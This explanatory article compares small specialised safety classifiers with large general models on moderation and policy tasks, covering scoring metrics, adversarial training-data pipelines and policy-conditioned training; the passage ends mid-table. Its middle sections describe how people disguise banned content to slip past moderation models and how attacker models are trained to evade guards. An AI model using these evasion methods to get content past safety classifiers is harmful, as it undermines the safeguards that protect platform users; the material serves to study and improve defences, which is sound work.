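# Whether small specialised safety models match large general models on adversarial safety tasks

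## What is being compared, and how it is scored

A specialised safety model is a language model trained mainly to spot harmful content, apply a written set of rules, or check what an AI agent is about to do. Most are small, usually with between half a billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the common measure of its size), while the largest general-purpose models have hundreds of billions. Several groups now report that their small models match or beat much larger ones at safety tasks. Whether they do depends on which models the testers compared them with and how they scored the results.

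### The jobs, and the models that do them

The oldest of the jobs is content moderation, in which the model judges whether a user's message or a chatbot's answer is harmful. When applying a policy, the model instead goes only by rules that the operator of a service has written. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to label posts about cheating, which hardly any general list of harms would include. The newest job came with agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. A safety model can judge another model's tool calls, such as a request to forward emails to an outside address, or it can use tools itself, for example to look up the current regulation before ruling on a post.

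The easiest way to do any of these tasks is to prompt a general model to act as the judge, which requires no training. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese safety questions, notes that such judges are flexible and give reasons, but their verdicts can shift with the wording of the prompt and with hostile framing of the material. It also cites work in which changing only the judge's prompt, with the judge model kept fixed, changed the measured rate of harmful responses.

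A guard model returns little more than a verdict. Alibaba's Qwen group gives a worked example for its guard model, Qwen3Guard. Given a question about how to make a bomb, the model outputs the label "Unsafe" on one line and the category "Violent" on another. Given the same question with a chatbot's refusal, it outputs the label "Safe" and an extra line recording the refusal. A streaming version labels each token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot writes, so a service can cut off an answer partway through.

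Some specialised models do more than give verdicts. Yuvion, from Alibaba's Security AGI Lab, can also explain which rule a post breaks, answer questions about safety policy, extract names from documents and call tools. The drawback is that its training has to cover all of these tasks, whereas a guard model can be trained only for verdicts.

Before December 2023, developers who wanted a filter for a chatbot could use tools made for moderating online content, such as the Perspective API. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) criticised those tools because they did not separate a user's request from a chatbot's answer, enforced one fixed policy, did not let outsiders retrain them, and used models that were too small. Meta's replacement was a 7-billion-parameter model built with a dataset of only 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The team chose the smallest Llama 2 partly to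 keep running costs down. WildGuard and ShieldGemma followed in 2024, and in 2025 came GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Qwen3Guard came out later in 2025, with 1.19 million training samples according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). At the end of that October, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes the operator's policy as part of its input. Yuvion came out in June 2026. In August, *Introducing Shieldstral* (Mistral, 2026) presented a 3-billion-parameter model that also takes its policy at the time of use. In October, *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) described a Capital One model that reasons at length only about the policies it rates as difficult.

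The main change over those years is in how models get the policy. OpenAI explains that a conventional classifier is never given the policy. It infers one from thousands of labelled examples, so a new policy requires new training. Many guard models have a built-in taxonomy, which is a fixed list of harm categories. A policy-adaptive model takes the policy as input each time, so it needs no retraining when the policy changes. In practice, the distinction between fixed-taxonomy and policy-adaptive models is not always clear. Kazemi Rad and colleagues class Llama Guard as a fixed-taxonomy model, but Inan and colleagues designed it to take the list of categories as input and reported success with new lists. Kazemi Rad and colleagues also class Qwen3Guard as adaptive, though its developers describe nine fixed categories and a strictness setting.

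### Why anyone wants a small one

A guard can check every message before it goes through, so users may have to wait for it. The smallest model in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) takes 7.8 milliseconds per prompt and uses about 1 gigabyte of memory on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU (the type of processor that runs most language models). Kazemi Rad and colleagues used four older A100s and measured 0.83 seconds per example for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 17 seconds for gpt-oss-20b, a general model from OpenAI.

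Much of that gap comes from whether a model writes out its reasoning, not from its size. Models produce text one token at a time, so writing out reasoning makes a model of any size slow. *RealGuard* (2026) compares two 8-billion-parameter guards. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, takes 792 milliseconds, while RealGuard, which keeps its reasoning in the network's internal states, takes 57 and scores slightly higher on user requests. AdaGuard with full reasoning, on a base of about 4 billion parameters, averages 11.6 seconds, about three times as long as the 3.9 seconds taken by Gemma 4, a general model with 26 billion parameters. More reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy either. In the same tests, raising the reasoning effort of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard from low to high increased its time from 8 seconds to 63 and lowered its average score on the fixed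 test sets from 91 to 83.

Cost follows a similar pattern. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches. In areas such as biology, it runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant material to the expensive reasoning model. For agent pipelines, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) assumes that speed and volume make the largest models impractical as judges, so its main tests use cheap general models from the big companies, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Any comparison should include these models, because an operator on a budget can choose them too. Costs also vary widely among frontier models. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for applying policies, GPT-5.5 scored best, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 scored above 52% at a much lower cost than the most expensive models, and Gemini-3.5-Flash scored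 close to 50% at the lowest cost. The saving from a small specialised model therefore looks much larger when the comparison is with GPT-5.5 than with Gemini-3.5-Flash.

The remaining reason is control. An operator that runs a model on its own machines keeps its users' messages in-house, does not depend on a paid service, and can train the model further. Mistral says that Shieldstral runs on a single GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory. TechInformed, citing the model card, reports that the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard also fits into 16 gigabytes, so a model's parameter count is a poor guide to the hardware it needs.

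Total parameter count is also a poor guide to computation. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of its network into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore has two sizes: total parameters, which the operator has to keep in memory, and active parameters, which are used to process each token. Alibaba puts both in its model names, so Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one of the general models it compared with Yuvion, has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active. It needs about fifty times as much memory as a dense 8-billion-parameter model, but only about twice as much computation per token. AdaGuard's makers say that it rivals models several times its size, but the 20- and 26-billion-parameter general models in its results are mixtures of experts. They differ from a dense 4-billion-parameter model in memory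 and serving cost, but hardly in computation per token.

### The claim, and four comparisons inside it

Yuvion's developers make the small-model claim most clearly. Alibaba released the model in two sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, each based on the Qwen3 general model of the same size. The developers say the 8-billion version outperforms most of the leading models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max, on several safety tasks. *Yuvion VL* (2026) makes nearly the same claim for the 8-billion version of a related model that also handles images, comparing it with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-Plus.

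The small model could still lose on many tasks, since the claim covers only "several". OpenAI does not publish GPT-5.4's parameter count, so outsiders can't tell how much larger it is than the small model. GPT-5.4 is also no longer the leading model to compare against, since *SafePyramid* already reports results for GPT-5.5.

There is a bigger problem with phrases like "beats larger models", which is that they can refer to four quite different contests.

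Comparing a specialised model with its own base model shows what the safety training added. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives F1 scores for both (explained below; higher is better). On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, the 20-billion-parameter safeguard model scores 82.9% and its base model 78.7%. On ToxicChat, a set of real user questions to an open-source chatbot, the safeguard model scores 79.9% and the base model 75.9%. The training added about four points on both sets. The 120-billion-parameter safeguard model scored no higher than the 20-billion-parameter one on either set.

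Small guard models also compete with larger guard models. Mistral's claim for Shieldstral is a comparison of this kind, as are the English results in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. There the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 88.1 over seven sets of prompts, against 75.9 for Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) and 70.0 for ShieldGemma (27 billion). The 88.1 overstates how well the model would do in use. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in a strict mode and safe in a loose one, and the average takes whichever mode scored better on each test set. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers. With either mode held fixed, the published scores average just under 85, which is still far above Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma but below two guards with 7 billion parameters, WildGuard (85.8) and PolyGuard (87.0). Size explains very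 little here, since ShieldGemma does no better at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion. Beating ShieldGemma is not evidence that a small guard can match a large general model such as GPT-5.4.

Another comparison is with a general model of the same size, which someone with one modest GPU could use instead. This model can be harder to beat than the base model, which may be a generation old. Yuvion starts from Qwen3, and Alibaba has since released a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. If the newer model did the job equally well with a good prompt, the special training would be unnecessary. Too many papers skip this comparison. The English tables for Qwen3Guard contain only guard models, and AdaGuard's main results include no general model near its size.

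The most publicised comparison is with the largest general models, and in OpenAI's results the winner depends on the test set. The 20-billion-parameter safeguard model beats gpt-5-thinking on the 2022 moderation set, 82.9% to 79.8%, but loses on ToxicChat, 79.9% to 81.0%. A truthful report of only one of these results could therefore favour either model.

### What the scores measure

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. Model A flags 90 of the harmful items and raises 45 false alarms. Model B flags 70 and raises 10 false alarms.

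Recall is the share of harmful items that a model flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which is 90 out of 135 for A. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the model flags, which is 45 out of 900 for A. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

| | Model A | Model B |
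|---|---|---|
| Harmful items missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 45 | 10 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Macro F1 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| F1 weighted by class size | 0.95 | 0.96 |

A and B have nearly the same F1 score, but B misses three times as much harmful material, and A wrongly flags more than four times as many innocent users. A is clearly better as a first filter before a careful reviewer, because the reviewer can clear false alarms but cannot recover what the filter missed. Many operators would prefer B for blocking posts automatically.

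A and B could even be the same model. Shieldstral returns a score between 0 and 1, and the operator decides how high the score must be before the service acts. The model behaves more like A as that threshold is lowered and more like B as it is raised. When a paper reports a single F1 figure, that figure applies to one chosen threshold.

The last two rows of the table can mislead anyone who compares scores across papers. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, here harmful and harmless. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size, which raises the score here because the harmless class is larger and easier to classify. The same answers from Model A therefore score 0.77, 0.87 or 0.95, depending on the metric. Yuvion's developers use macro F1 for content classification, and *RealGuard* uses weighted F1.

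OpenAI found that gpt-oss-safeguard beat gpt-5-thinking on an internal evaluation that is stricter than any of these. Each model receives several policies at once and gets credit only if it is right about every one. A model that is right 95% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score about 77%.

F1 also depends on how much of the test set is harmful, which the people who build the set decide. If half of the items are harmful and both models keep the same recall and false positive rate, A scores 0.92 and B scores 0.82. If only one item in a hundred is harmful, which may be closer to the traffic of an ordinary service, A falls to 0.26 and B to 0.50. If every item is harmful, a model that flags everything gets a perfect score. Recall and false positive rate do not change with the mix in this way, so a paper that reports both is far more useful to an operator than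 one that reports only F1.

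## Building training data from attempts to evade moderation

People who want to get banned material past a moderator rarely write it plainly. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), the technical paper on Alibaba's text model, describes a case of someone looking for an illegal gambling device. A general model blocked the plain request and a euphemistic one, but let through a third version that read like an ordinary product enquiry. A model trained mostly on plain violations can come to rely on certain words, and fails when they change. Developers therefore add disguised violations to the training data, but it is difficult to get enough of them with the right labels.

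Yuvion's developers divide their training data into five types. General data, such as ordinary question answering and reading comprehension, preserves the model's broad language ability. Safety-domain data teaches the model the harm categories and how to judge a post against a policy. Adversarial data contains violations disguised to evade moderation. Agentic data records multi-step work with search and other tools. Synthetic and expert-written data covers rare or complicated cases. The developers do not give the size of any of the five, so other groups cannot reproduce the mixture.

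### Collecting and sorting the disguises

The developers give the most detail about how they collected their adversarial test set, though the same steps would work for training data. They began with real violating posts from shopping, social and local-service platforms and anonymised them. A language model then selected those with clear signs of disguise. The disguises they list include substituted words, similar-sounding words, characters split into parts, inserted symbols and coded expressions. Others hide the meaning of the whole post through euphemism or a misleading context.

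Sorting the disguises by type shows developers where they need more examples. A program can make many of the surface changes, but adding a misleading context requires a language model to rewrite the whole request. If the trained model misses far more posts of one type than of the others, that type is probably too rare in the data. But a disguise that gets past the screening model never enters the collection, so human moderators have to supply those cases.

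Most groups don't have Alibaba's traffic. For *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple had people write seed examples, some of them borderline, for each risk category. Language models then listed related concepts, put them into realistic requests and varied the style. Together with paraphrases of existing prompts, this produced a million prompts, half safe and half unsafe.

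Technical vocabulary can also hide harm, even when nobody has altered a word. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk, so someone asking how to obscure haircuts is asking for help with misrepresentation. A guard that doesn't recognise the term may fail to flag the request. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a 7-billion-parameter guard for finance, medicine and law. The group, from the Korean university KAIST and KakaoBank, collected Wikipedia page titles in the three fields, including over 600,000 in finance. They removed people, places and companies automatically, used GPT-4o to keep terms that could figure in a harmful request, and had three people vote on the rest, which left 2,646 terms. GPT-4o then wrote harmful prompts around each term, using the opening of its Wikipedia article as background.

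### Keeping the harm in the variant, and the label right

When a language model rewrites a harmful post, the result may be harmless or unreadable. If the rewrite is still labelled "harmful", training on it teaches the guard to flag harmless text. In their test, Yuvion's developers have a separate language model rate how much of the original meaning each variant keeps. A variant that people can't read scores zero, even if it got past the guard. A training pipeline can use the same rating to discard bad variants.

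Ilin and colleagues filtered their data in three ways. The most unusual filter uses the training loss, which measures how far the classifier's prediction is from an example's label. Mislabelled examples keep a high loss because the model still gets them "wrong" after several passes through the data. The researchers added a term to the training objective that spreads the losses of individual examples apart, so that probable errors form a separate high-loss cluster, which they then deleted.

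Their other filters compare each synthetic prompt with real ones and have several language models vote on its label. On ToxicChat, a classifier trained on the million unfiltered prompts had an F1 of 55, and one trained on only the prompts that resembled real ToxicChat examples had 77. That was the highest ToxicChat score in the paper, but the filter had selected prompts that resembled data from the same source as the test. The researchers give no score for this filter on any other test set.

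Choi and colleagues had three models from different companies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max, label each example. Each model wrote out its reasoning and chose one of 13 harm categories or "unharmful". The researchers kept an example only if at least two models chose the same category, so they discarded it if all three judged it harmful but chose different categories. This rule removed 4.8% of the generated domain examples. The researchers also dropped any example whose final label contradicted what GPT-4o had been asked to write, such as a prompt that was meant to be harmful but was labelled "unharmful".

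Several of the authors work in banking, and they reviewed the financial portion of the 2,275-item test set. Their labels agreed closely with the models' labels, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. However, they were correcting the models' labels rather than labelling from scratch, which tends to raise agreement. No doctor or lawyer checked the medical and legal items.

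### Training a generator to find hard examples

A million random variants will include many that the classifier already handles easily. Ilin and colleagues tried to produce difficult ones on purpose, with a small classifier of 300 million parameters and a generator of 7 billion. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the small classifier and record its loss on every training example.
2. Discard the 20% of examples with the highest loss, since many of these probably have wrong labels.
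3. From the remainder, keep the examples with above-average loss. The researchers call these "hard but learnable".
4. Train the generator on those examples and have it write 10,000 new ones.
5. Train the classifier again on the new examples.

Another version replaced the generator's ordinary training with reinforcement learning, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each output against others in its group. The reward was the classifier's loss on the generated text, so examples the classifier got wrong received higher rewards.

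This reward is flawed because it can favour mislabelled examples over difficult ones. Suppose the generator has to write a harmless prompt. If it writes one that is harmless but looks suspicious, and the classifier gives it a 40% chance of being safe, the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.9. If it writes an obviously harmful prompt instead, and the classifier correctly gives it a 2% chance of being safe, the loss is about 3.9. The generator's reward is over four times as large for the mislabelled prompt.

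When the researchers read the output, they found unsafe prompts where the generator should have written safe ones, and the reverse. One prompt labelled safe was a request for a way to manipulate people. Other reinforcement learning methods failed more visibly because the generator's output degenerated into repeated words and symbols. Mislabelled prompts are harder to spot because they are fluent and the rising reward looks like progress.

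*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) describes an earlier pairing of generator and classifier for multilingual data. That generator also learns from examples the classifier misjudged, with a penalty for moving too far from its original version. Ilin and colleagues used a similar penalty. Such a penalty can help keep the text fluent, but it does not check whether a prompt fits its label. An independent judge would have to do that before the generator gets its reward.

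The table gives the classifier's F1 scores, in percent, from experiments by Ilin and colleagues. The lower two training sets combine three public datasets.

| Training data for the 300-million-parameter classifier | OpenAI 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 63.2 | 49.2 | 84.6 | 82.9 |
| Original data, cleaned by loss | 64.8 | 58.9 | 98.8 | 86.7 |
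| With 1 million synthetic prompts | 64.7 | 55.4 | 88.1 | 85.5 |
| Three datasets, cleaned | 59.5 | 68.6 | 83.9 | 81.8 |
| Three datasets, cleaned, plus 10,000 hard examples | 61.5 | 57.2 | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| Best earlier results, as cited | 81.4 | 66.9 | 86.1 | 75.8 |

Deleting suspect examples improved F1 at least as much as adding a million synthetic prompts on all four test sets. But adding synthetic prompts did better on ToxicChat and the OpenAI set when measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers every possible threshold. More synthetic prompts did not always help. F1 on ToxicChat was 58.9 with 100,000 of them and 55.4 with a million.

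The 10,000 hard examples raised F1 by two to three and a half points on three test sets and lowered it by more than eleven on ToxicChat. HarmBench contains only harmful items, so the gain there could come from flagging more of everything. On ToxicChat the area under the curve rose from 73.7 to 78.3 while F1 fell, which means the classifier had got better at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones but its threshold was now in the wrong place. An operator seeing this pattern should reset the threshold before discarding the new data. The reinforcement learning version did no better than plain training of the generator, and after a second round both measures were clearly worse (47.0 and 69.4).

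The claim that small models can "match or even outperform much larger counterparts" has little support here. In the one direct comparison, the 300-million-parameter model scored 23.1 on ToxicChat and 79.3 on WildGuard, against 20.7 and 73.5 for Mistral-7B. Both had the same kind of training on existing data, without synthetic or adversarial examples, so those examples can't explain the result. The small model later reached 49.2 on ToxicChat with only three passes through the data, which suggests that the first comparison showed neither model at its best. That comparison also used a learning rate five times the one the researchers later used for a generator of Mistral-7B's size. The researchers take the best earlier results in the table from a 2024 paper on compressing guard models and do not state the size of the model that produced them. The comparisons include no large general models like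 GPT-5.4.

### Adding harmless look-alikes

If every disguised or sensitive-sounding example in the training data is harmful, the model can learn that disguise or sensitive wording means harm. Choi and colleagues saw signs of this in other guards, some of which, including Llama Guard 3, detected more harmful prompts after an attack method disguised them than before. The researchers suspect that these guards missed the technical meaning of the original prompts and flagged the disguised ones for their odd form. Such a guard would presumably also flag a harmless message in the same form.

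Choi and colleagues wrote harmless prompts about the same sort of sensitive terms as the harmful ones. In their insider trading example, the harmful prompt asks how to profit from confidential information, and the harmless one asks how companies prevent the practice. Vocabulary alone cannot separate the two, so the model has to identify what the user wants. Their guard, ExpGuard, still scored below WildGuard on XSTest, which checks whether a model overreacts to harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with an F1 of 92.9 against 94.5.

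Harmless look-alikes that developers write themselves may also be too easy. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested this on two detectors of prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an AI system reads. It added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the detectors' training data and kept everything else the same. False alarms fell on harmless test prompts that followed similar templates, but remained on prompts from outside sources, which are closer to real traffic. Harmless posts that moderators have wrongly removed would probably make better training material, at least for an operator with an appeals process.

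Yuvion's developers describe disguised examples that are unsafe but mention no harmless ones in the same disguises. They report a very low false positive rate, 0.29% for the 8-billion-parameter model, but they measured it on ordinary instructions that hardly resemble violations. Results on their own fixed test of spam and flooding, the category where harmful and harmless posts are hardest to tell apart, suggest a problem with closer cases. Safety training lowered the 8-billion model's macro F1 on this test from the base model's 60.9 to 41.9, and it also lowered the 32-billion model's score. The developers explain that some normal shopping-platform messages look much like spam, which made scores in this category unstable for all models. Macro F1 does not show whether Yuvion flagged too many of those messages or missed too much spam.

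### How much general data to keep

Training only on violations can also erase abilities that the base model had. Yuvion's first training stage, in which the model reads policies, risk categories and known evasive expressions, also includes a smaller share of general text. The final 32-billion-parameter model averages 79.9% on 33 general tests, close to its base model's 81.0%. Accuracy on a test of function calling (writing correct requests to software tools) fell more sharply during training, from 64.7% in the base model to 45.1% after safety fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on tool use raised it only to 54.6%. It exceeded the base model's score only after further training on search, when it reached 66.2%.

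Whether such a loss matters depends on what the model is used for. A guard model never has to call a tool, so its developers can give up more general ability than Yuvion's developers could.

However, even a narrow guard needs a broad range of safety data. About 65% of ExpGuard's 56,653 training examples come from outside its three fields of finance, medicine and law, mostly from hand-written datasets. When Choi and colleagues removed the hand-written part, the average F1 fell from 85.7 to 81.3 on public prompt tests and from 78.5 to 73.9 on public response tests. The prompt score on their own test of the three fields did not fall, so testing prompts only in those fields would have missed the decline.

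### Feeding new misses back in

Evasion changes, so a dataset goes stale. Yuvion's developers describe a loop with three sources of new evasions:

- In self-play, an attacker model rewrites harmful content until it gets past the current version of Yuvion.
- An automated search tries combinations of known methods, such as paraphrase, mixed languages and changed context.
- Live traffic supplies new patterns that real users have come up with.

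Successful evasions go into the next round of GRPO training. The developers also use human operators' corrections and quality checks, which they sort by cause. They add new background text when a miss comes from an unknown term or rule, and more adversarial training when it comes from a new kind of disguise. Before release, each version has to pass the developers' tests and the cases that the last version got wrong.

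Self-play is cheap, but it finds only the weak points that the attacker model can find, which may not be the ones people use. Live traffic is realistic but includes only the evasions that somebody noticed. The developers say each cycle yields a model "strictly harder to evade", but they publish no cycle-by-cycle scores.

Scores from another loop suggest that additional rounds soon bring smaller gains. *FORK* (2026) alternated four updates of an attacker with four of a guard. Most of the guard's improvement came in the early rounds. After that, the average success rate of attacks stayed between 33% and 38%, and the attacker kept making small gains against each new guard. Completion of harmless tasks remained above 81%, so the guard had not become safer just by blocking everything. These results all come from the 65 cases used for training, where each case accounts for about 1.5 percentage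 points, and may not hold for new cases.

A loop can also make the guard worse by training it on mislabelled examples, such as an attack counted as a miss when the rewritten text is no longer harmful. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a procedure for guards on AI agents that avoids several such problems. It runs the agent's tool calls in an isolated environment and drops failed calls and any case that the verifying model can't judge. It pools the remaining cases with older examples so that the guard still detects earlier attacks, and it puts equal numbers of compliant and violating cases in each training batch. Test cases never influence updates to the guard.

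A guard that forgets starts missing attacks it used to catch, so an operator has to keep the old cases and rerun them. Memorisation is harder to notice, because a guard that has memorised known attacks does well on the tests people tend to use. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) checks for it by looking for a large gap between each guard's accuracy on published prompts and its accuracy on newly written ones.

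### What the adversarial data contributes

An ablation tests what one ingredient contributes by training the model again without it and comparing the results. Yuvion's developers ran ablations for background knowledge, which added about four points on their in-house tests, and for training on tool use, but not for adversarial data. The adversarial data may well explain their models' results on disguised content. Better knowledge of slang and policy, reinforcement learning, or simply more training on Chinese moderation could also explain them, and the paper doesn't separate these possibilities.

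On the ExpGuard paper's own test, ExpGuard had an F1 of 93.3 for prompts and 92.7 for responses, compared with 84.4 and 77.4 for WildGuard. In an ablation that removed the finance, medicine and law training data, the prompt score fell to 85.3, so nearly all of the lead on prompts came from that data. The response score fell only to 92.0, still far above WildGuard's. Aegis-Guard, another 7-billion-parameter guard, was a closer rival on responses, with a score of 87.2. The test items came from the same pipeline as the training data, which favours ExpGuard, and the comparison included no large general model.

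Choi and colleagues also retrained ExpGuard with 270 extra prompts in which an automated attack tool had disguised harmful requests from the three fields. These made up less than half a percent of the data. The original ExpGuard was only marginally better than WildGuard at detecting such attacks, but the retrained version clearly beat every guard in the comparison. One of the four attack methods in the test was the tool used to make the extra prompts, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that tool. Detection rates on harmful prompts also don't show whether the retrained guard flags more harmless ones.

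*DARWIN* (2026) has the best-controlled of the available ablations. It compared two guards trained with the same budget and number of examples. The guard trained on attacks that kept adapting to it caught 95.0% of harmful items across nine test sets, compared with 89.6% for the guard trained on a fixed collection of attacks. Ilin and colleagues did not train a control on 10,000 ordinary examples, so their gains could come from having more data rather than from its difficulty.

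*Reflect-Guard* (2026) reports a drawback that recall alone does not show. It compared ordinary fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 with a version that also taught the model to reflect on a prompt before giving a verdict. Reflection raised recall on 796 adversarial prompts from about 84.5% to 92.1%, but lowered overall F1 from 86.0 to 84.2. Prompting the untrained guard to reflect had no effect. The experiment varied the training method, not the share of adversarial data, but any developer of an attack-resistant guard should check whether catching more disguised violations makes it somewhat worse at judging ordinary traffic.

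## Training a model to apply a written safety policy

A shopping platform that bans devices for cheating at cards can use a model to enforce that rule in two ways. It can train the model on the rule and then send it only the posts, or it can send the rule with each post to a model trained to apply written rules. Alibaba's Yuvion mainly takes the first approach, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral take the second. Rule changes are slow under the first approach, but the second depends on the model understanding a rule that may not have appeared in its training.

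### Putting the policy into the weights

Yuvion starts as an ordinary Qwen3 chat model. *Yuvion LLM* describes three stages of training. The first two teach the model to judge content, and the third teaches it to use tools.

In the first stage, continued pretraining, the model reads text and predicts each next token, as it did in its original training. It learns by reducing this loss:

loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

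A token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the model gave it 0.1. The text that the model predicts worst therefore changes it most. Besides policies and known evasions, Yuvion's training data includes entries from knowledge bases, which the developers write out both as three-part records and as full sentences. An entry might link "liu bing", literally "ice skating", to drug use. The records are meant to establish the relation between the two terms, and the sentences show the model how people express it.

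After this stage the model knows more about the rules, but nobody has yet taught it to decide cases with them. Supervised fine-tuning does that. Each training example has a piece of content, an instruction and a model answer, and the loss counts only the answer:

loss = −Σ log p(answer token | content, instruction, earlier answer tokens)

The instruction varies across training examples, so a single model learns all of Yuvion's tasks, from giving verdicts to answering questions about policy, on both ordinary and disguised violations.

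Fine-tuning has the drawback that each example has only one reference answer. If the model writes an equally good explanation in different words, the loss still counts against it. GRPO avoids this by scoring whole answers. The model samples several answers to the same item, a reward function gives each a number, and the training procedure compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

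Say the item is a disguised advert for a gambling device. One answer blocks it and cites the right rule, for a reward of 1. Two block it but cite the wrong rule, for 0.5 each. The last lets it through, for 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.354, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The loss then uses these advantages as weights:

loss = −average over items of Σ advantage × p_new(answer) ÷ p_old(answer)

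Here p_old is the probability of the answer under the version of the model that sampled it, and p_new is its probability under the current version. Reducing the loss makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and has no direct effect on the middle two.

An answer's advantage depends on the answers sampled with it. If the rewards had been 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, the half-right answer would have had an advantage of +1.73. If all four answers had earned the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from the item, which is a good reason to train it on evasions it sometimes misses. The division also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give the same four advantages as the gambling example. That is a problem if the reward comes from another model's rating of an explanation, because differences that small may be noise.

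Yuvion's reward is based on whether the final decision is right, whether it fits the policy, how good the reasoning or attribution is, and whether the model stays reliable on disguised or complicated inputs. In their account of this stage, the developers don't say how these criteria are weighted. The weights would matter to an operator that has to tell sellers which rule they broke, because a reward based mostly on the verdict would do little to discourage the model from citing the wrong rule.

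### What the safety knowledge contributed

Yuvion's developers tested the effect of the knowledge data by training two versions of the model that were identical except that only one saw part of this data during continued pretraining. Including it raised the average score on twelve in-house tests from 79.68 to 83.64. Scores rose by 24.2 points on the test for insults, from 70.64 to 94.84, and by 11.4 points on the test for meaningless text. Scores on four tests fell slightly, by at most 2.1 points.

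The test for insults accounts for half of the overall gain, and the average improvement on the other eleven tests is 2.1 points. The developers' main results also include a test for insults, on which the untrained base models score 90.65 (8 billion parameters) and 94.22 (32 billion). If it is the same test, the version without knowledge data had become much worse at recognising insults than the model it started from, and the knowledge data mostly repaired that damage. That would still be useful, but it would be weaker evidence that the model had learned something new about policy.

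Both versions were also intermediate checkpoints, fine-tuned on less data than the released model. More fine-tuning might have repaired some of the same damage without the knowledge data.

### Supplying the policy at the time of use

OpenAI further trained its open-weight general models, gpt-oss, to reason from a supplied policy before labelling content, according to its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). The operator writes the policy, chooses low, medium or high reasoning effort, and can read the model's reasoning along with the label. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, according to OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The smaller has 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active, so it needs only a little more computation per token than a dense 3-billion-parameter model.

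Shieldstral is a dense model of that size, and its design avoids written reasoning altogether. As *Shieldstral* (2026) explains, the operator turns each rule into a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" A separate instruction sets the context and how strict the model should be. The model processes the question and the content once. The software then takes the raw scores (logits) that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no", and converts them into the model's score:

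score = e^(z_yes) ÷ (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

With z_yes at 2 and z_no at 0.5, the score is 0.82, which is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the content counts as a violation.

The yes/no format also let Mistral combine public datasets with different harm categories, because labels such as "toxic" in one dataset and "hate speech" in another could both be converted into answers to questions. Mistral wrote a separate conversion procedure for each dataset and varied the phrasing of each instruction and question so that the model would not depend on particular wording. The training set had about 54.1 million samples, of which 45.2 million came from public text datasets, 4.4 million were written with help from a language model, and 4.5 million included images. The number of distinct texts is smaller, because the same text appears with several questions and Mistral duplicated some of the "yes"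 samples.

Models rarely learn fine distinctions between rules from public datasets, so Mistral used a language model to write the extra 4.4 million examples. The language model receives a harmless text and two neighbouring categories, such as physical violence and kidnapping. It rewrites the text to break the first category's rule but not the second's, and writes a question about each. The rewritten text appears in the training data twice, once with the first question and the answer "yes", and once with the second question and the answer "no". A model that has only learned to recognise harmful content will get one of the two questions wrong.

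Mistral trained one version on public data alone and another on public and generated data. The released model's parameters are a weighted blend of those of the first version (0.3), the second (0.6) and the general Ministral-3B-Instruct model (0.1). The table shows why blending was necessary, using scores on a validation set that Mistral built from neighbouring categories. The last column is calculated from the other published figures, which imply that about 63% of the texts break the rule being tested.

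| Version of Shieldstral | Precision | Recall | F1 | Compliant texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | about 8% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | about half |
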